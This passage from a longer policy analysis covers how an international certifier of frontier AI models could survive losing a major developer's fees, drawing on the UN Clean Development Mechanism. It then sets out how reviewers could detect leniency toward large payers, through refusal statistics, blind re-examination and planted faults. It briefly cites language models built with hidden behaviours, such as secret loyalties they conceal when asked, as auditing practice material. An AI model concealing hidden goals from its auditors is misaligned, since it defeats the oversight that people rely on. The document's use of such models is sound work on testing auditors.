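Governments can also apply pressure, and the IAEA's experience shows that many pay late. If the United States and China supplied most of the core budget, the certifier would depend on A's government instead of on A. The core budget is small enough to avoid this, because thirty countries could fund it for about $2 million a year each, and most of them would have no frontier developer to protect.

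## Planning for a payer that stops paying

If developer A stopped paying, public money could keep the certifier's decision-makers in their jobs, but the certifier would still need money to pay the examiners. It would have more time to find that money if it knew about the loss in advance, which would depend on why the payments stopped.

### How the certifier could lose a payer

Suppose the certifier splits its $200 million budget by revenue, using audited accounts from two years earlier.

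| What happens | When the certifier would probably know | Yearly loss in the ten-company example |
|---|---|---|
| J falls below the revenue threshold | A year or more ahead, from its accounts | $1m |
| D and E merge | Months ahead, from the announcement | Nothing, or $27m with a 15% cap |
| A goes bankrupt | Months ahead if A publishes accounts, perhaps days if it doesn't | $60m |
| A refuses to pay | On the day the payment is due, unless A sues first | $60m |
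| The US government forbids payment | The same day for sanctions, perhaps a year ahead if it leaves the treaty | $193m |

The small losses tend to come with the most warning. The certifier could get earlier notice of a bankruptcy by requiring each developer to report quarterly how long its cash would last, but it could do little to predict a refusal to pay or a ban.

The certifier would at first lose the same amount whether A went bankrupt or refused to pay, but the effect on other developers would differ. If A went bankrupt, its customers would probably move to its rivals, which could then easily afford A's share of the bill. If A refused to pay, it would keep its customers and save $60 million a year while its rivals paid more.

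### The Clean Development Mechanism

One international certifier has already seen its fee income collapse. The United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) certified carbon credits under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty. A wind farm in India, for example, could earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it saved and sell its credits to governments and companies with emission targets. The secretariat of the UN climate convention, the UNFCCC, ran the scheme and charged fees. UNFCCC's *Quarterly report* (2014) gives the fee as 10 cents for each of the first 15,000 credits a year and 20 cents for each one after. Larger projects paid part of this in advance when they registered.

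Governments helped cover the running costs at first, while the secretariat put most of the early fees into a reserve. The reserve had reached $20 million by March 2007 (UNFCCC, *Status of income and expenditure and status of pledges*, 2007). By September 2008 the CDM was paying for itself (UNFCCC, *Status of income and expenditure to support CDM activities*, 2008), and from 2009 it held $45 million in reserve.

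Its income then rose sharply, largely because companies hurried to register projects before the European Union, a major market, tightened its rules. From 2013 the EU would accept credits from new projects only if they were in the least developed countries, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Summary of the 70th CDM Executive Board Meeting* (2012). UNFCCC's *Executive Board Annual Report 2013* (2013) lists some 7,200 requests for registration or credits in 2012, more than 1,500 of them in December. The price of credits was already collapsing. Carbon Market Watch's *Annual report* (2013) attributes the collapse to weak climate targets, which left too few buyers, and lenient rules, which had created too many credits.

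| Year | CDM income | CDM spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $36.1m | $31.0m |
| 2011 | $70.7m | $35.1m |
| 2012 | $114.3m | $41.8m |
| 2013 | $32.7m | $33.4m |
| 2014 | $9.2m | $30.7m |

The figures up to 2012 come from UNFCCC's *Interim financial statements for the biennium 2012–2013 as at 31 December 2012* (2013) and include a little interest. UNFCCC's *Quarterly report* (2013) shows that income fell from $19 million in the first quarter of 2013 to $2.6 million in the last.

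Income fell by 92 percent in two years, but spending fell by only 27 percent. UNFCCC's *CDM two-year business plan and management plan 2013–2014* had warned that staff costs would be hard to cut as fast as income could fall. The plan forecast income of $25 million for 2014, nearly three times the actual amount. It also assumed that the CDM would still have a meaningful role, and kept 165 of 177 posts.

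The CDM survived because it had large savings. At the end of 2012 it had the $45 million reserve and another $147.7 million in surplus, enough for more than four and a half years at that year's rate of spending. The money lasted much longer because the secretariat kept cutting costs and some fees still came in. In 2021 the CDM spent $14.5 million and received $22.3 million, according to UNFCCC (2022). But in the first half of 2025 it received $0.6 million, and that November governments decided to close it. Under their decision, published by UNFCCC (2025), requests for credits ended in June 2026 and transactions end on 31 December 2026, 14 years after the peak.

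The number of projects starting the CDM's approval process, which fell from 2,276 to 346 in a year, was a better guide to its health than its high income in 2012. An AI certifier that charged for each application could have a similarly misleading boom in income if developers rushed to submit models before a stricter rule took effect. It should therefore base its budget on the training runs that developers have scheduled rather than on last year's fees.

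The reserve worked well, but an AI certifier would struggle to build one like it. The CDM's fees weren't tied to its costs, so in 2012 alone it collected $73 million more than it spent. A levy that raises only the approved budget leaves no surplus. The CDM also had far fewer projects to assess once applications fell, and an AI certifier couldn't count on a similar drop in its workload.

A large reserve can also be diverted to other uses. Governments moved $40 million of the CDM's money to its successor in 2021 and approved the transfer of another $26.8 million in 2025. This was reasonable because the CDM was winding down, but an AI certifier's founders should state what its reserve is for and who may withdraw from it.

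Some of the money may already be owed. The CDM had about $76 million at the end of 2024, including the reserve, but UNFCCC's *Presentation on CMP agenda item 05* puts the CDM's net assets at $55 million. Most of the gap is probably money owed for staff benefits, such as health insurance for retired employees. The presentation also allows for $10 million in refunds of fees that companies had paid in advance.

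### Losing the largest payer

If A stopped paying, the certifier would lose $60 million a year, or 30 percent of its $200 million annual budget. Its reserve, 10 percent of the budget, would cover that loss for four months. Replacing A's fees for two years, which might be long enough to win a court case or change the fee rules, would take $120 million. A 5 percent surcharge would raise $10 million a year, so the certifier would need 12 years to save that much, and A could easily leave before then.

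If the certifier spent 10 percent less in the first year and 20 percent less in the second, it would use $60 million of its savings instead of $120 million. The CDM made deeper cuts in two years. But most of the certifier's budget goes to staff, so it would lose examiners when A's models might need more attention.

A new certifier therefore needs starting capital or a government guarantee. Thirty countries could provide the full $120 million with one-time payments of $4 million each. They could also pay some of the running costs while developers' fees built up in a reserve, as happened in the CDM's early years. The CDM's successor started with money from the CDM. Governments have asked the successor to pay $30 million to a climate adaptation fund once it can cover its own costs (UNFCCC, 2022), so the starting capital works a little like a loan.

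Another source of money for the reserve is what the certifier can't spend at first because it hasn't hired enough people. If it spent only 73 percent of its first budget, as the European Commission did with its budget for supervising platforms in 2025, it would have $54 million left. Its founders could let it keep such surpluses until the reserve was full.

The certifier has reason to hold a larger reserve than the US drug regulator, which collects fees from so many companies that losing one would affect it much less. Developers might still object that $120 million is too much to leave idle, since it would pay for 31 weeks of work and the drug regulator is allowed to hold at most 14 weeks' worth of fees.

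Even $120 million would last only about seven months if the US government stopped American developers from paying. That would be enough time to close properly, but not to find other funding. The certifier would have to make final payments to its staff, hand over unfinished examinations and securely delete its copies of secret models. The CDM's closure gives some idea of the work involved, since governments allowed up to $8.3 million for its last months and told the secretariat to keep its records for at least 15 years.

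### Prepayment and suspended certificates

Prepayment would keep the certifier from doing work that nobody pays for. Until 2018, the CDM's secretariat issued credits before collecting its fee, which owners had to pay before they could trade the credits. After the price collapse, many owners left their credits unclaimed. According to UNFCCC's *Regular report* (2025), unpaid fees for finished work peaked at $60.9 million in August 2018 and still stood at $46.4 million in June 2025. The debt stopped growing once owners had to pay when they requested credits.

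If A had to pay before the year began, the certifier would learn of a refusal sooner, but it would still be $60 million short. It might also have to return some prepaid application fees if developers withdrew their models. In March 2013 the CDM refunded more in registration fees for withdrawn projects than it received in new registration fees, according to UNFCCC (2013).

Threatening to suspend A's certificate would put strong pressure on it to pay if the law or A's customers require one, since A's bill is tiny next to its revenue. If nobody requires one, A would lose little more than the right to display the certification logo.

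The CDM's unclaimed credits show how weak this penalty can become. The secretariat held back credits until their owners paid a fee, much as a certifier might suspend a certificate. The fee was at most 20 cents a credit, yet the secretariat did not expect to collect the unpaid fees in 2017 because of market conditions (UNFCCC's *Quarterly report* (2017)). By mid-2025, owners still hadn't paid the fee on 236 million credits. The secretariat will cancel any that remain unpaid on 1 July 2027, but that gives owners who have ignored their credits for years little reason to pay.

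Where certificates matter, the certifier could begin by refusing to examine the non-paying developer's new models, which is a more believable threat than cutting off its current users. The certifier should also clearly label any suspension for non-payment, so that customers don't conclude that the model is dangerous.

Suspension makes little sense if A can't pay. If A is bankrupt, its models may need closer supervision while administrators look for a buyer. The certifier could keep examining them and make the buyer settle the debt before taking over the certificates. If the US government had forbidden payment, suspension would punish A for obeying the law and might give the government a reason to leave the scheme.

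### Who covers the shortfall

The certifier could divide A's share among the other developers. The levy formula does this automatically at the next billing, but each departure raises the fees of those that stay.

| Developers still paying | Levy as a share of AI revenue | Largest bill |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.10% | A: $60m |
| All except A | 0.14% | B: $71m |
| All except A and B | 0.22% | C: $89m |
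| All except A, B and C | 0.40% | D: $80m |

Even 0.4 percent of revenue wouldn't ruin D, though its bill would have quadrupled. If B left, it would probably be because A had left without consequences and no longer had to wait for examinations, not because of an extra $21 million. Reallocation is therefore fairly safe if the law makes everyone pay and one company goes bankrupt, but in a voluntary scheme it could easily lead more developers to leave. Capping increases in bills at, say, 20 percent a year would give the remaining developers time to adjust, but the certifier would need other money to cover the shortfall in the meantime.

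Member governments could accept a standing duty to cover the missing fees. If each government covered its own companies, the United States would owe the certifier company A's $60 million. That would work if the company went bankrupt or refused to pay, but not if the US government had itself blocked the payment. A duty shared by all members would be safer. The World Bank relies partly on such a promise. Its members have agreed to provide more capital if the bank needs it to repay its lenders, though the bank has never had to ask.

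Governments may be slow to pay under the guarantee, as they were in reimbursing the costs of chemical-weapons inspections. The founders could arrange a bank loan in advance, backed by the guarantee, so that the certifier had cash within days. They would also need a penalty for governments that didn't pay. Curl suggests withholding privileges of membership, and notes that the United Nations suspended Lebanon's voting rights in 2023.

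Curl would also be flexible with members that can't afford their fees. During Greece's debt crisis, the European physics laboratory CERN temporarily suspended the country's fees instead of expelling it. A certifier could let a struggling developer such as J pay in instalments. But it should publish the conditions and offer instalments only to companies that can prove they are short of cash. Otherwise, A could ask for the same treatment while the certifier was examining its next model.

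A guarantee could make refusal less risky for A, since the certifier would carry on regardless. A should therefore still owe the money.

The guarantee doesn't have to be very large if the certifier also has an ordinary reserve and the other developers stay. Suppose A stops paying just after the others have received their bills for the year. The certifier is $60 million short that year. It then raises the other nine developers' bills by 20 percent the next year, which brings in $168 million and leaves a gap of $32 million. Another 20 percent rise covers the full budget in the third year. The total shortfall is $92 million, of which the ordinary reserve covers $20 million. Thirty governments could cover the other $72 million by contributing $2.4 million each.

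## Checking whether the certifier stays independent

A certifier that could survive losing any one developer's fees might still be lenient with those that pay it the most. A single approval wouldn't prove leniency, because examining a model takes judgement and an honest team can pass a model that later causes harm. An outside reviewer would need to find a pattern of leniency across many decisions, or test the certifier with cases whose right answer the reviewer already knew.

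### Signs that money is affecting decisions

A reviewer with access to the certifier's files could look for five warning signs, though each could also have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | What to compare | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large payers get fewer refusals or conditions | Decisions on models with similar test results | Large developers have better safeguards |
| Approvals bunch before deadlines | Approval dates and faults found later | Staff are clearing their desks |
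| Examiners drop tests after complaints | The original test plan and the tests they ran | The test was faulty |
| Staff leave for developers | Their last decisions about the new employer | Developers hire the best examiners |
| Budget requests follow developers' wishes | The request and the certifier's own workload estimate | The workload fell |

Bunching is easy to see in American drug reviews. In a 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a pending priority drug in the sixth month, when the review deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen nearly twelvefold from its sixth-month peak. Approvals showed no such peak before the deadlines existed.

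Regulators also rush when no formal deadline is near. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that nearly 19 percent of drug approvals in their international sample came in December, more than double the average for other months. Drugs approved in these rushes had more harmful side effects. Cohen and colleagues think regulators were trying to finish pending work before the new year, and found no sign that companies had timed their applications to take advantage of this. A cluster of approvals is therefore evidence of haste, but before attributing it to fees, a reviewer should check whether models from the developers that pay the most are overrepresented in it.

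The best evidence on departing staff comes from the US patent office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied over a million patent applications, which the office assigns to examiners roughly at random within each specialty. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them, and the effect was strongest when firms were hiring. Later patents cited these patents 21 to 27 percent less often, which suggests they were of lower quality. Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that none of this proves explicit deals.

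A certifier would make too few decisions for such an analysis. An examiner on a team of 15 would also have less power than a patent examiner, whose supervisor often just signs off on the work. When an examiner leaves to work for a developer, the reviewer could instead re-examine any recent approval of that developer in which the examiner played a leading part.

A reviewer can't tell that a test was dropped unless someone wrote down the original plan. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, recommend that evaluators record a plan before testing and justify any later change. A reviewer could then check whether changes followed complaints from the developer. Examiners still need freedom to follow up unexpected findings, so the certifier should let them add tests easily but make it hard to remove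 any.

A reviewer can check the certifier's budget requests by reading the documents, without statistics. If the certifier estimates that it needs 80 examiners but requests 60 after developers complain about the cost, its managers should have to explain why.

### How long refusal rates take to reveal a bias

Suppose an unbiased certifier would refuse 20 percent of applications and a lenient one 10 percent. With 20 decisions a year, they would refuse four and two models on average. If each decision is independent, the chance of exactly k refusals in n decisions is:

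C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here p is the refusal rate and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k decisions out of n. The unbiased certifier has a 1.2 percent chance of making no refusals in a year, a 5.8 percent chance of making one and a 13.7 percent chance of making two. It would therefore make two or fewer in about 21 percent of years, so one such year is weak evidence of bias.

| Result | Chance if unbiased | Chance if lenient |
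|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer refusals in 20 decisions | 21% | 68% |
| 10 or fewer in 100 decisions | 0.6% | 58% |
| 13 or fewer in 100 decisions | 4.7% | 88% |

Five years of decisions give much better evidence. An unbiased certifier would refuse ten or fewer out of 100 less than 1 percent of the time. But a reviewer who suspected bias only at ten or fewer refusals would miss the lenient certifier 42 percent of the time. A reviewer who raised the limit to 13 would catch the lenient certifier 88 percent of the time, but would wrongly accuse an unbiased one about one time in 21.

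Comparing individual developers is harder still. If ten developers each submitted two models a year, an unbiased certifier would have an 11 percent chance of refusing none of a given developer's models in five years. At least one of the ten would probably avoid refusal by chance, and if that developer was A, the largest payer, the result would look like favouritism.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer knows the right refusal rate, which nobody knows for AI. Refusals might fall simply because developers have improved their safeguards.

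Five years is too long to wait in any case, because by then the lenient certifier would have approved about ten models that it should have refused. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that traditional standards change over years while AI capabilities change within months. The certifier would have to replace many of its tests during those five years, so the 100 decisions wouldn't all be based on the same tests.

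### Checks that need fewer cases

In blind re-examination, a second team examines a random sample of models without knowing what the first team found, much as engineering colleges repeated auditors' readings in Gujarat. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) introduced this for firearms evidence. An AI certifier would have to run both examinations before announcing its decision, because otherwise the second team would know the result. The second team should also use different AI tools, since *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that testers built on the same family of models share its blind spots.

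Two honest teams will sometimes disagree, but neither should always be the more lenient. If they were equally strict and disagreed on seven models, the certifier's team would have a 1 in 128 chance of being more lenient on all seven. The reviewer could get results sooner by comparing judgements on individual safeguards, though several judgements about one model aren't independent evidence.

American bank supervision shows what a second team can reveal, although its examiners don't work blind. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* found that federal supervisors give harsher ratings and that banks report more bad loans under them. It also found that states with more lenient supervisors have more bank failures.

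It is less clear why the state regulators were lenient. A summary on the website of Sumit Agarwal, one of the researchers, gives their reliance on bank fees as part of the reason. But Tabakovic and Wollmann list a later version of the study among work that tended not to find regulatory capture. So a second team can show that the first was lenient, but not necessarily that money was the reason.

**Planted cases.** A reviewer can also submit something with a known fault and see whether examiners catch it. GAO's *Energy Star Program* describes how Congress's auditors submitted 20 invented products to a US government scheme that labels energy-efficient goods. The scheme certified 15, including a petrol-powered alarm clock, rejected two, and did not reply about the other three. Twenty cases were enough because the right answers were obvious. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*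 reports that the scheme then began to revise its standards and certification process.

Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* describes how journalists submitted a fictitious hip replacement, based on a banned design, to private certifiers in Slovakia and the Czech Republic and won provisional approval in both countries. One certifier varied its fee according to whether the product passed, and a representative said they were on the manufacturer's side, not the patients'. Two cases can't show how common this was, but a reviewer who finds that a certifier's fee depends on the result doesn't need more cases to question its independence.

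Planted cases can also go unrecognised in routine work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Houston laboratory submitted 973 planted cases to its own analysts between 2015 and 2018. The analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) records no unsatisfactory results in the 51 planted firearms cases that the laboratory reported between December 2015 and June 2021. But examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3 percent of the comparisons that had a known answer, perhaps partly because some of the evidence was poor. A reviewer should therefore count inconclusive answers separately, or people examining AI systems could avoid mistakes by never reaching a finding.

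The reviewer would struggle to test examiners with a fake frontier model, because they would notice an unknown developer at once. It would have to alter a real submission instead, for example by switching off one safeguard in the examiners' copy or deleting an incident from the logs. The reviewer should make the change itself, inside the certifier's secure facility, so that the developer can't warn friendly examiners.

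Models with planted faults are already available for practice. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 language models in *AuditBench* with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that the models don't reveal when asked. Examiners might recognise these models, but the reviewer could still use them to learn how many faults a competent team should find. The planted faults should vary in how hard they are to detect. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI auditor caught one reversed risk factor in all three attempts but missed another, which changed the predictions less, all three times.

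If a competent team finds 90 percent of planted faults on average, it would miss four or more out of ten only about 1 percent of the time, while a team that finds half would miss that many 83 percent of the time. Ten planted faults could therefore reveal poor work within a year.

To test for favouritism, the reviewer could plant the same ten faults in the models of large and small payers. If examiners found nine in the small payers' models and four in the large payers', chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in the large payers' favour about 3 percent of the time.

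If models cause serious harm after approval, the reviewer can ask whether examiners missed warning signs. Among 337 drugs, Carpenter and colleagues found that the odds of a later safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high for those approved in the last two months before a deadline. Because withdrawals are rare, the plausible range is wide, from about 1.5 to 32 times. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. But a study of 222 drugs, summarised by Brennan (2017) in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, also found more safety problems among drugs approved near their deadlines.

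Incidents are useful because they measure what people care about, but only after the harm has happened. Cohen and colleagues also note that popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them. Developer A's models would have the same problem, so the reviewer should adjust incident counts for how much people use each model.

Public auditors that developers don't fund can read the certifier's emails and question its staff in private. In 2003, the US health department's inspector general surveyed FDA staff. Carpenter and colleagues recount that reviewers worried they had too little time to debate applications, and that deadlines encouraged a rush to finish drug labels. A survey can't prove that decisions were wrong, but it can reveal such problems before a drug injures anyone. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit report could serve a similar purpose for American verifiers. An international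 reviewer should survey every examiner anonymously, asking whether anyone had mentioned a developer's payments while discussing its model.

### Who should commission and pay for the review

Member governments without frontier developers should commission the review, because they have no company to protect or rival to hurt. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting several governments appoint and remove the board of a body that oversees AI auditors, so that no single government controls it. The reviewer should publish its findings without asking the certifier's permission.

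Kalkar and colleagues propose paying for repeat examinations from a protected reserve within a fund financed by companies. Neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto these examinations. This would spare taxpayers the cost and might suit a market with many private evaluators. Public money is safer for reviewing a sole certifier, because a reviewer paid with company money would depend on the same few companies as the certifier.

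These checks would cost about $15 million a year, which thirty governments could cover by paying $500,000 each. Re-examining four of the year's 20 models at $3 million each would cost $12 million. Twenty planted faults at $100,000 each would add $2 million, and a staff survey and data analysis would add perhaps another $1 million.

### What should trigger a change of funding

Governments should agree on the response to each finding before the certifier opens. Otherwise, A's government could dispute every bad result.

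| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Examiners miss faults equally often for all developers | Improve tests, training or staffing first |
| Examiners miss more faults in large payers' models | Lower the cap on any one payer's share and re-examine those payers' certificates |
| Someone used a payer's money as an argument about a decision | Remove that person and pay for the approval panel entirely from public funds |
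| The certifier requests too little after developers complain | Base the next budget on an outside estimate |

Poor work alone doesn't justify changing how the certifier is funded, since a taxpayer-funded certifier could also have weak examiners. If the work is still poor after better training, the reviewer should check whether examiners are being lenient with all developers to protect the certifier's income.

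The new cap could start from the thresholds used in other professions. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that rules in those professions typically treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of the firm's annual fees. It adds that frontier AI may need a higher limit because so few companies develop it.

A lower cap shouldn't save A any money. If A's payment to the certifier fell from $60 million to $30 million and it owed nothing else, A would profit from having influenced the examiners. A should therefore owe the other $30 million to the member governments, which would have to replace that sum in the certifier's budget whether or not A paid them.

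Kalkar and colleagues propose giving no new work to an evaluator with serious or repeated failings. Governments couldn't easily do that to a sole certifier, because every new model would then have to wait. They could instead have the second team examine the large payers' models until the certifier passed a fresh set of planted tests.
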